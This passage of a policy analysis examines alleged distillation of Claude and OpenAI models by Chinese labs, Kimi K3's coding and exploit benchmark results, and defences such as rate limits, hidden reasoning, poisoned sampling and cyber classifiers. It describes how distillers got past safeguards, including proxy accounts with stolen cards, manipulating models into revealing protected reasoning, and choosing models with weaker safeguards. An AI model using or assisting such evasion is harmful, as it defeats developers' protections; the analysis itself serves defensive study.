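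The Chinese government made a similar argument on 27 July, in its first direct reply to the accusation against Moonshot. The Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry called them smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

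The commerce ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude's outputs. The ministry defends distillation as a technique, which the US agencies also accept as legitimate. In the statement Xinhua carried, the ministry didn't address the fraudulent accounts or the number of exchanges.

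Some American companies also object to the campaign against distillation. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American AI companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit could have forced both sides to produce their records, including Anthropic's logs and the Chinese companies' training data.

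## Kimi K3: strong at coding, weaker at exploits

Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of copying Claude's coding and agent work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, came close to the best closed models at that work but was far behind them at writing exploits. One proposed explanation is that Anthropic's safeguards kept exploits out of the text that Moonshot could copy. If that is right, the safeguards that stop hackers from using a closed model also lengthen the cyber lag.

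### Coding and agent results

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot AI acknowledges in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but its coding scores are close to theirs.

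| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| Program Bench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 70.8 | 63.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| PostTrain Bench | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 34.3 |
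| MLS Bench | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 35.5 | 40.4 |
| Kimi Code Bench (Moonshot's own) | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 64.2 |
| Average of the eight coding tests | 64.3 | 65.2 | 61.9 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 73.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 59.9 |
| Automation Bench (office workflows) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 22.7 | 12.9 |

K3 beat Fable 5 on three of the eight coding tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on six. The averages are only a rough summary, because the tests use different scoring methods. The testing company Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,668 points for professional work and Fable 5 at 1,760. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3 would win about 37% of direct comparisons with Fable 5.

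Moonshot ran K3 in its own coding tool on several tests, which could have raised K3's scores. On DeepSWE, though, K3 scored almost the same (67.3) with the leaderboard's tool. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable 5's scores may partly reflect Opus 4.8's work.

### The joint UK and US evaluation

A week after the launch, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking skill. Its main component was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a short description, the source code and the official repair. It can run commands, rebuild the engine and use a debugger. It then has to get as far as it can through 16 milestones:

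1. Run the code that the repair changed (2 milestones).
2. Trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the repaired one (3).
3. Read and alter memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from such flaws (4).
4. Escape the sandbox, and find, read and alter memory anywhere in the program (5).
5. Take control of the program and run code of the attacker's choice (2).

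A program checks the milestones with secrets that change each time, so code that only prints a claim of success gets no credit. To show that it can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, an exploit must return a random number that the checker has just hidden there.

K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading US models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models ran their own code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none. The percentages give credit for partial progress, so K3's 32.2% doesn't mean it could write a working exploit for a third of the flaws. If every milestone counts equally, a model that triggered every flaw but got no further would score 5/16, or 31%.

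On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten in AISI's testing, and K3 may be no worse than GPT-5.5. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. For a model with a true rate of 60%, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

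The contrast between coding and exploits becomes clearer if GLM-5.2 serves as the starting point. The share of the distance from GLM-5.2 to the leading US models that K3 covered is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{K3} - \text{GLM-5.2}}{\text{leading US models} - \text{GLM-5.2}}$$

On the eight coding tests, K3 closed more than 90% of the gap to Fable 5, the leading model. On the cyber range it closed 34% of the gap (6 of 17.5 steps), and on ExploitBench it closed 15% (7.8 of 51.8 points).

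UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how they had to host K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber skill depends on ExploitBench alone. AISI had planned to give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, according to Import AI, but the joint assessment doesn't include the narrow tasks. Refusals can't explain the low scores, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes switched off the safeguards around the US models, so the scores compare what the models can do. Ordinary customers of the closed models would get much less help.

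### The allegation about Fable 5

On 22 July, the day before the institutes published their results, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation against U.S. models", and that it switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Quartz reports that he also accused the company of using Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars Chinese companies from buying, in Thailand. In September the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable 5.

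Neither Kratsios nor the agencies published account logs, copied text or a test of K3's weights. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. In its July reply, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

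One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, did reply in public. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports his argument that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so if the accusation were true, Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. He joked that this would be a Guinness World Record.

His starting date is wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company released Fable 5 on 9 June. It suspended the model for all users on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5's release, and Fable 5 had been public for about 18 of those days.

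Anthropic alleges that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about 45 days, or about 640,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 1.9 million exchanges in the three days in June alone. If each exchange was one step of a 40-step programming task, that would be about 48,000 complete task records, enough for a substantial round of fine-tuning.

Using the text would have been harder. Moonshot must have finished most of K3's initial training before 9 June, since a model that large takes far longer than five weeks to train. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text comes early in post-training, before a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning, which is why Lambert doubts that Fable 5 played a part. Moonshot says that late in development an early version of K3 was already doing most of the team's optimisation of low-level GPU code, which suggests that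 the model was good at coding well before its launch.

Fable 5 may still have played a smaller role. Moonshot could have fine-tuned one of the specialist models behind K3 on Fable 5's outputs in June and merged it in July. It could also have used Fable 5's answers to filter data. But the dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 is the main source of K3's coding skill. Older Claude models are much more plausible teachers, because by February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with them.

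### Did Claude's safeguards leave a gap in K3's training?

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few exploits. K3 could then match closed models on ordinary tests without learning their advanced hacking skills.

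Fable 5's cyber classifier covers much more than exploit writing, including scouting a network and moving between machines (The Hacker News, 2026). A separate classifier screens for distillation. Anthropic says it set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the version it introduced in July also flags some routine coding and debugging.

The Decoder says the institutes' results support this explanation, because with their safeguards off the US models showed skills that their public versions hardly show. But that would be true even if Moonshot had never trained on Claude's text. The explanation assumes that Moonshot did so on a large scale, which nobody has proved for K3.

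A more basic problem is that classifiers can keep a skill from a student model only if the teacher has it, and until 2026 Claude models could do little with V8. Anthropic found that only its models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress inside the engine's sandbox. In Lee and Brumley's main test, published in May, only one model could reliably go further.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
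|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The numbers are tasks out of 41 on which a model reached that level in at least one of three runs.)

Even if Moonshot had copied everything Opus 4.7 could write about these flaws, with no classifier blocking any of it, the text would have contained no complete exploit. Mythos Preview's exploits were out of reach with or without classifiers, because Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. Fable 5 was the first publicly available Claude model that could write complete exploits, and Moonshot had at most 18 days with it. Blocked outputs can therefore explain very little of K3's failure to run its own code on any task. They might explain somewhat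 more of its results at the lower milestones, where older Claude models' outputs would have been useful training data.

The results on the range also fit the explanation poorly. The classifier covers network attacks as well as exploits, yet K3 closed twice as much of the gap with the leading models on the range as it did on ExploitBench. This evidence isn't decisive, because general skill at long tasks might have helped K3 more on the range. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, triggered flaws without building on them before Fable 5 existed.

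Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro later scored almost 16 points higher than K3 on ExploitBench, though Xiaomi's access to Claude was subject to the same kinds of classifiers. So even if the classifiers did limit K3's exploit skill, an open-weight developer could still get well past K3's level while they were in place.

### Other explanations

K3's exploit score may reflect the usual lag. CAISI had earlier measured GPT-5.5, from April, at 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 was still below that in July, so it was more than three months behind, which is consistent with the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for other open models. The leading US scores came after a sudden improvement in exploit writing. Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview a big jump and says earlier models could rarely produce exploits that run an attacker's code. If K3's exploit score reflects the usual lag, the surprising result is that K3 almost matched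 a five-week-old closed model at coding.

Some of that closeness may come from the tests. All five models in the coding table score between 82.7 and 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Epoch makes the same point about cyber tests, where scores near the maximum hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 until harder tests such as ExploitBench appeared.

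The usual lag is only part of the explanation. K3 beat GPT-5.5 on all eight coding tests but scored 8.5 points lower on ExploitBench. The exploit scores come from separate assessments, and GLM-5.2's score rose by three points between them, so the true difference could be a little larger or smaller. If K3 does rank below GPT-5.5 on exploits, it was weaker at them than its coding skill would suggest, even compared with an older model.

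Too little security practice would explain that reversal well. OpenAI may have given GPT-5.5 more hacking tasks during reinforcement learning than Moonshot gave K3. Moonshot's launch post describes long programming sessions, chip design, research and office work, and its full table of results includes no security test. This is weak evidence, since a company has good reasons not to advertise a model's hacking skill. But such tasks are also expensive to build. Each ExploitBench environment takes up about 80 gigabytes and needs nine separate builds of the engine. A developer would want thousands of environments, and Lee and Brumley made only 41.

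A shortage of computing power would normally hurt coding as well as hacking, so it can't easily explain by itself why K3 is strong at one and weaker at the other. It could contribute indirectly, because exploit attempts are long and a developer short of chips might well spend its computing on programming first. In Lee and Brumley's test, an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 at list prices, and successful ones usually took between 110 and 200 turns. Gordon reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", and Moonshot says K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of computing than Kimi K2's. If Kratsios is right about the GB300 chips, the shortage was less severe than outsiders assumed.

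Token limits seem to have had little effect on ExploitBench results. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns, and the weaker models mostly got stuck before using them all. With prompts that encouraged models to keep going, Kimi K2.6 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 3 tasks, up from 0, and GPT-5.5 did so on 22, up from 13, but the prompts didn't get either model to run its own code. The limit of 100 million tokens could matter more on the range, which K3 finished once.

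The software around the model might also have lowered K3's scores. Moonshot warns that K3 becomes unstable if the software doesn't pass all of K3's earlier reasoning back to the model at each step. The institutes don't say whether their setup passed it back.

### Later tests of K3 and its successors

Irregular ran its own copy of K3 after Moonshot published the weights. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on bounded tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first did so in early 2026, so the lag on this test was again several months. K3 completed nothing in FrontierCyber, which consists of open-ended research on real software.

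Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic security knowledge than with reliability over long operations. K3 may know the individual techniques but have had too little practice combining them in an attack. A model that had never seen exploits should do badly on bounded tasks too, and a general weakness at long work doesn't fit K3's score on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming projects, which was the highest in Moonshot's table.

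K3 does better on *NexBench*, the security company MindFort's own test of exploits against a real target. It ranks below GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 but above GPT-5.5, which ranks above it on ExploitBench. K3 may be especially weak at V8, one of the hardest targets in common use, and better at ordinary ones. NexBench's ranking needs some caution, because it also places K3 above GLM-5.3, which Anthropic and Lambert consider close to Mythos Preview at exploits.

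GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are better tests of the idea about blocked outputs than K3 is. Their developers had months when Fable 5 was public and could write exploits, but its classifiers blocked that output. Yet GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept pace with Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges. Either the developers got exploit text despite the classifiers, or they found another way to teach the skill. The classifiers may have delayed the developers, but did not keep exploit skill out of open models for long.

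### How to tell the explanations apart

Anthropic could test the effect of blocked outputs directly, because it has both the classifiers and the answers that they block. It could fine-tune two private copies of an open-weight model on the same coding and agent work by Mythos 5. One copy would also get exploit work that the classifiers would have blocked, and the other an equal amount of extra coding. If $E$ is a copy's score on ExploitBench, the effect of blocking is

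$$\Delta = E_{\text{with exploits}} - E_{\text{extra coding}}$$

Anthropic could then give both copies the same reinforcement learning on security tasks and measure $\Delta$ again. If the difference disappeared, a developer with enough security environments could make up for the blocked text. If it stayed large, the classifiers would be blocking text that reinforcement learning can't easily replace.

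Other researchers can do part of this with K3's public weights. They could train it briefly on exploit tasks that don't involve V8 and then repeat ExploitBench. A quick improvement would suggest that K3 had received too little training on exploits. They could also test it with a token limit several times higher and the software Moonshot recommends, which would show how much the institutes' setup had lowered its scores.

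The pattern of K3's failures could also help explain why it is weaker at exploits. Finding the cause of a memory error in a compiler and triggering a flaw in V8 take similar skills, but Claude's classifiers are much more likely to block the second task. If K3 did far worse on the second kind of task while closed models did equally well on both, the cause could be either that blocked Claude outputs were missing from K3's training data or that K3 had too little security practice in training. Only Moonshot's training records could show which, because they would list the Claude text and the security tasks it used.

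## Hidden reasoning, account checks and other limits on API access

Fable 5's classifiers blocked exploit work, but the model still answered most other requests, and rivals could train on the answers. To slow such training while still selling access, a developer can restrict who gets an account, how much output each account can collect, how much each answer reveals, or which skills the public model offers.

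### How little each account has to collect

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text, close to the 4.3 billion in the training set DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges, or only 7 to 17 for each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report if divided evenly.

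The true number of exchanges may be higher, because coding agents resend earlier text with every request. In the earlier example of a 40-step programming task, each exchange added only about 1,100 new tokens. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would take 3.6 million exchanges, or about 150 per account, which is still fewer than two a day over three months.

If a distiller needs $N$ exchanges and has $A$ accounts, each with a limit of $r$ exchanges per day, the collection takes

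$$T = \frac{N}{A\,r}$$

days. With 400,000 exchanges to collect and 24,000 accounts, a limit of 10 per day would hold the distiller up for less than two days. To stretch the collection to three months, the developer would have to allow each account one exchange every five days, which no paying customer would accept. With a more usable limit of 100 per day, the same delay would require keeping the distiller to 44 accounts. Rate limits therefore help only if it is hard to open accounts.

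Actual distillation campaigns have used their accounts at very different rates. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
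| Alibaba against Claude, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 860 |
| Z.ai against Claude, June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi against Claude | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests passed to Claude | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July 2026 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |

A limit of 100 per day would have slowed Alibaba and Z.ai, but probably not the other three. Campaigns can also involve few requests in total. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted just over 100,000 requests in one campaign against Gemini. At Lambert's rates, that would be 1 to 2.5 billion tokens.

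### Regional bans and identity checks

Chinese developers get around Anthropic's ban on sales to China by using proxy services, known as transfer stations, that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some of these services use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. An identity check when the account opens can't catch a stolen key, because the key's real owner has already passed the check.

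Anthropic can also demand identification later, if it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The extra checks also apply to honest applicants, including security researchers, who are among those meant to benefit from the cyber lag.

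Bans have so far inconvenienced distillers without stopping them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company, offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require an account.

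### Detecting coordinated accounts

Developers can also compare accounts to find groups that act together, as Anthropic did before its February report. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for subscriptions with unusually high usage, traffic as heavy as a large company's, and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. It also urges model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find, because a distiller that splits its requests among them may look small to each.

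Distillers can react faster than most investigations, and deleting an account doesn't recover the text it has already received. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that protection added a week after a model's release may miss much of the data collection. The earliest activity in the campaign against OpenAI dates from 1 July. OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation on 28 July, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users.

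Some campaigns also use requests from real people. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. Searching for repetitive prompts would miss most of this traffic. The practice also gives distillers varied, realistic prompts.

Stricter detection flags more honest users. Suppose 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers' accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so 82% of the flagged accounts would be honest. Combining several signals can lower that share, but the developer then has to keep more data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from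 its most capable models for 30 days so that it can compare requests over time. Customers whose agreements now prevent Anthropic from storing their data would lose that protection.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning limits what a distiller learns from each exchange, however many accounts it has. Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning traces by default since Opus 4. With Fable 5, it also began to shorten the remarks an agent makes between tool calls. These remarks may explain what the agent has found and what it will try next. A small model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases those that are 50 to 500 tokens long.

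There is some evidence that this works for cyber skill. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts and found that its protections clearly reduced the resulting student models' gains on agentic coding and offensive cyber tests, although the results for biology were mixed. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets about 10,000 or more transcripts and the student really improves on tests like these. But it describes the protections as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them, and a bug weakened one of them, the shortening of remarks, on one of Fable 5's services for a few days after launch.

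A bigger problem is that further training can erase the benefit of hiding a model's reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier tests of such protections, including Anthropic's, stopped after fine-tuning. They compared a small Llama student trained on a teacher's full reasoning with one trained on approximate reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second student did worse after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning both students performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of mathematics problems.

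The researchers found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They got the full traces for comparison by exploiting a weakness in the companies' protections, and they reported it to the companies. Google had already fixed it in Gemini, so the researchers could test only summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6.

Their explanation resembles the argument for a warm start. The student needs only enough of the teacher's method to succeed some of the time, not the teacher's exact reasoning.

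Suppose full reasoning traces raise a student model's success rate on hard tasks to 10%, and reconstructed traces raise it to 5%. In groups of eight attempts, 57% of groups would contain a success with full traces, compared with 34% with reconstructed ones. The second student would initially need about 1.7 times as many groups to get the same number with a success. Hiding the traces would then increase the computing the distiller needs, a real burden for a company short of chips, but would not deny it the skill.

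The penalty could be larger for hacking, because if success on a long network attack is very rare, halving the success rate almost halves the number of useful groups. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with students of up to 3 billion parameters. Anthropic tested cyber skill but not the effect of later reinforcement learning. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this effect on cyber skill, though it would matter most for the cyber lag.

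### Leaks of hidden reasoning in 2026

Giving customers a summary of the model's reasoning protects the full trace only if they can't recover it. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so an API can return either an encrypted copy of the trace or a reference to it, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. During 2026 it became clear that this arrangement had leaked reasoning at several companies.

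On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it didn't know whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

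The campaign peaked about a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so most of what it collected came too late for that model. If Moonshot was responsible, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, is more likely to have benefited. The count of 16,000 prompts covers two days and doesn't show how many produced usable traces.

Anthropic similarly accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of recovering full traces that Claude's API should have kept hidden. It also describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 different requests. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the successful ones on a larger scale. The protection is therefore hard to judge by its average success rate, because a distiller needs only one method that works.

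Outside researchers also found weaknesses. In August, some told OpenAI about a problem similar to the one in the July campaign. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that Xint had found a flaw that let reasoning traces move between OpenAI's models.

AI companies can fix such flaws. OpenAI fixed the one behind the July campaign, tightened sign-ups and expanded its monitoring. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced what it calls preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the messages and instructions that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Some honest developers will probably have to adapt software that edits old messages, for example to save space. But none of these fixes addresses what Javaheri and colleagues found, because their student models could learn from summaries that the companies deliberately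 provide.

A customer can also ask for the reasoning as part of the answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that grades other models' work. A distiller can ask it to explain its criteria, how it found errors and how it weighed them. An honest customer might need the same explanation to decide whether to trust the grade. A developer could remove the explanation, or steps from a mathematical proof, but the customer would then get a worse answer.

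### Altering outputs so that they teach badly

A developer could also leave the reasoning visible but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this while the teacher writes. The developer doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it runs a small model of its own as a proxy. For each token the teacher might write next, the method estimates whether training on that token would make the proxy worse, and it makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that would.

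Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights, $p_\phi$ its token probabilities and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on a set of test problems, so that a higher loss means worse performance. If the proxy took one small training step of size $\eta$ on token $v$, its loss would change by

$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\phi + \eta \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big) - \ell(\phi)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that training on the token would make the student model worse. Computing $\Delta$ directly would require a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generates a token.

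Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, $\Delta(v)$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, which is the same in either order. The developer can therefore move the proxy slightly in the direction that makes it worse, $g = \nabla \ell(\phi)$, and see which tokens become more likely:

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\phi + \epsilon g}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}$$

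It calculates $g$ once. After that, two runs of the proxy at each position give the estimate for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$\tilde q(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\tau} + \lambda \hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the usual sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poisoning.

In the line of code from the earlier example, the teacher gives `<` a probability of 0.70, `<=` 0.25 and `!=` 0.05. With $\tau = 1$ and values of −1, +1 and 0 for $\lambda \hat\Delta$, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05, so the teacher will now usually write `<=`. This could put a bug in the customer's program, whereas a second-choice word in an essay may do no harm.

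Savani and colleagues used a 7B model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student. The poisoning worked even though the proxy and student came from different model families. At a setting where the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, training on its traces left the student worse than no training. Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect only after the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

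The published examples show that a customer can receive a correct final answer with considerably damaged reasoning. At 82% accuracy, the reasoning reads normally apart from a few stray words at the end. At about 71%, a solution to a problem about selling paintings begins with the word "fiber" repeated several times and a refusal to help with sales calculations, but still reaches the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can also make a model switch languages in the middle of an English question.

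Reinforcement learning undid much of the benefit here too. Javaheri and colleagues poisoned a teacher's traces at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, students trained on the poisoned traces almost caught up with a student trained on clean ones after reinforcement learning. Only the highest strength did lasting damage, but no company could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance, and even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

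*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of a trace to reduce the damage. This also makes the changes harder to detect, which matters because a distiller that notices poisoned text can discard it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies already run quality checks to look for such countermeasures.

The agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. This spares most customers but depends on accurate detection. Customers flagged by mistake may never learn that they are getting slightly worse code, so they can't complain as they could about a ban. The altered answers may also do little harm to a distiller, which can run the code and keep only what passes the tests. Even that filtering may be unnecessary, since the OpenThoughts team found no clear benefit from removing wrong answers from training data.

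### Watermarks that survive into a student

A watermark could show whose text a model learned from, though it doesn't slow a distiller down. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Someone without the key doesn't notice. A student trained on enough of this text may faintly learn the same preference.

Faint traces can be enough if the tester can generate plenty of text. Suppose a student picks a favoured token 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. Over $n$ independent tokens, the deviation in standard errors is

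$$z = \frac{0.51 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

For 100,000 tokens this is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. Real tokens aren't fully independent, so a careful test would need more text.

Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often destroys such patterns, so a distiller could have another model rewrite the text before training on it. DeepSeek had R1-Zero's solutions rewritten in this way, though for other reasons. Watermarks also suit code poorly, because at many positions only one token is correct and the teacher model cannot favour another.

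### Withholding hacking skill

Cyber classifiers differ from all these measures because they try to remove a particular skill from the answers. Limits on volume are close to useless for protecting a narrow skill. CTF-Dojo raised Qwen3-32B's score by ten points with 486 solutions of at most 40 turns each. That is fewer than 20,000 exchanges, or less than one per account if they are spread over 24,000 accounts. But if the public model refuses to produce exploits, opening more accounts doesn't help, because they all get the same refusals.

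The best evidence that such limits can work comes from Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its attempts. This is the only distillation attack on Fable that Anthropic's report describes.

Z.ai still pursued the skill. Its researchers had turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag challenges, and they got another American developer's leading model to solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic says that Z.ai's employees chose these models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic doesn't name the other developer, but the federal advisory's claim that Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 makes OpenAI a likely candidate.

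If Anthropic is right, GLM-5.3's exploit skill came at least partly from a closed model's security work, and Fable's classifiers only changed which closed model Z.ai copied from. Anthropic has published no logs, and it benefits if people believe that its safeguards worked and a competitor's didn't. Z.ai could also have used the same challenges for reinforcement learning, so even accurate logs wouldn't show how much the copied solutions contributed.

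The case suggests that API safeguards delay distillation only as much as the weakest developer's safeguards do. A classifier on one model adds to the cyber lag only if a distiller can't get similar help from another. Once an open-weight model has the skill, API restrictions no longer matter for distillation. Closed developers could agree on a common standard for exploit requests, but each would lose legitimate security customers to any rival that didn't join.

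Classifiers also don't protect general skills. Anthropic says its experiments show that a student model trained on a frontier model's answers can become more useful for cyberattacks even when the answers contain little about security. This fits earlier evidence that long attacks depend on planning and careful use of tools. To withhold those skills, a developer would have to refuse ordinary programming work, which is most of what its customers pay for.

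### Keeping the strongest models to vetted users

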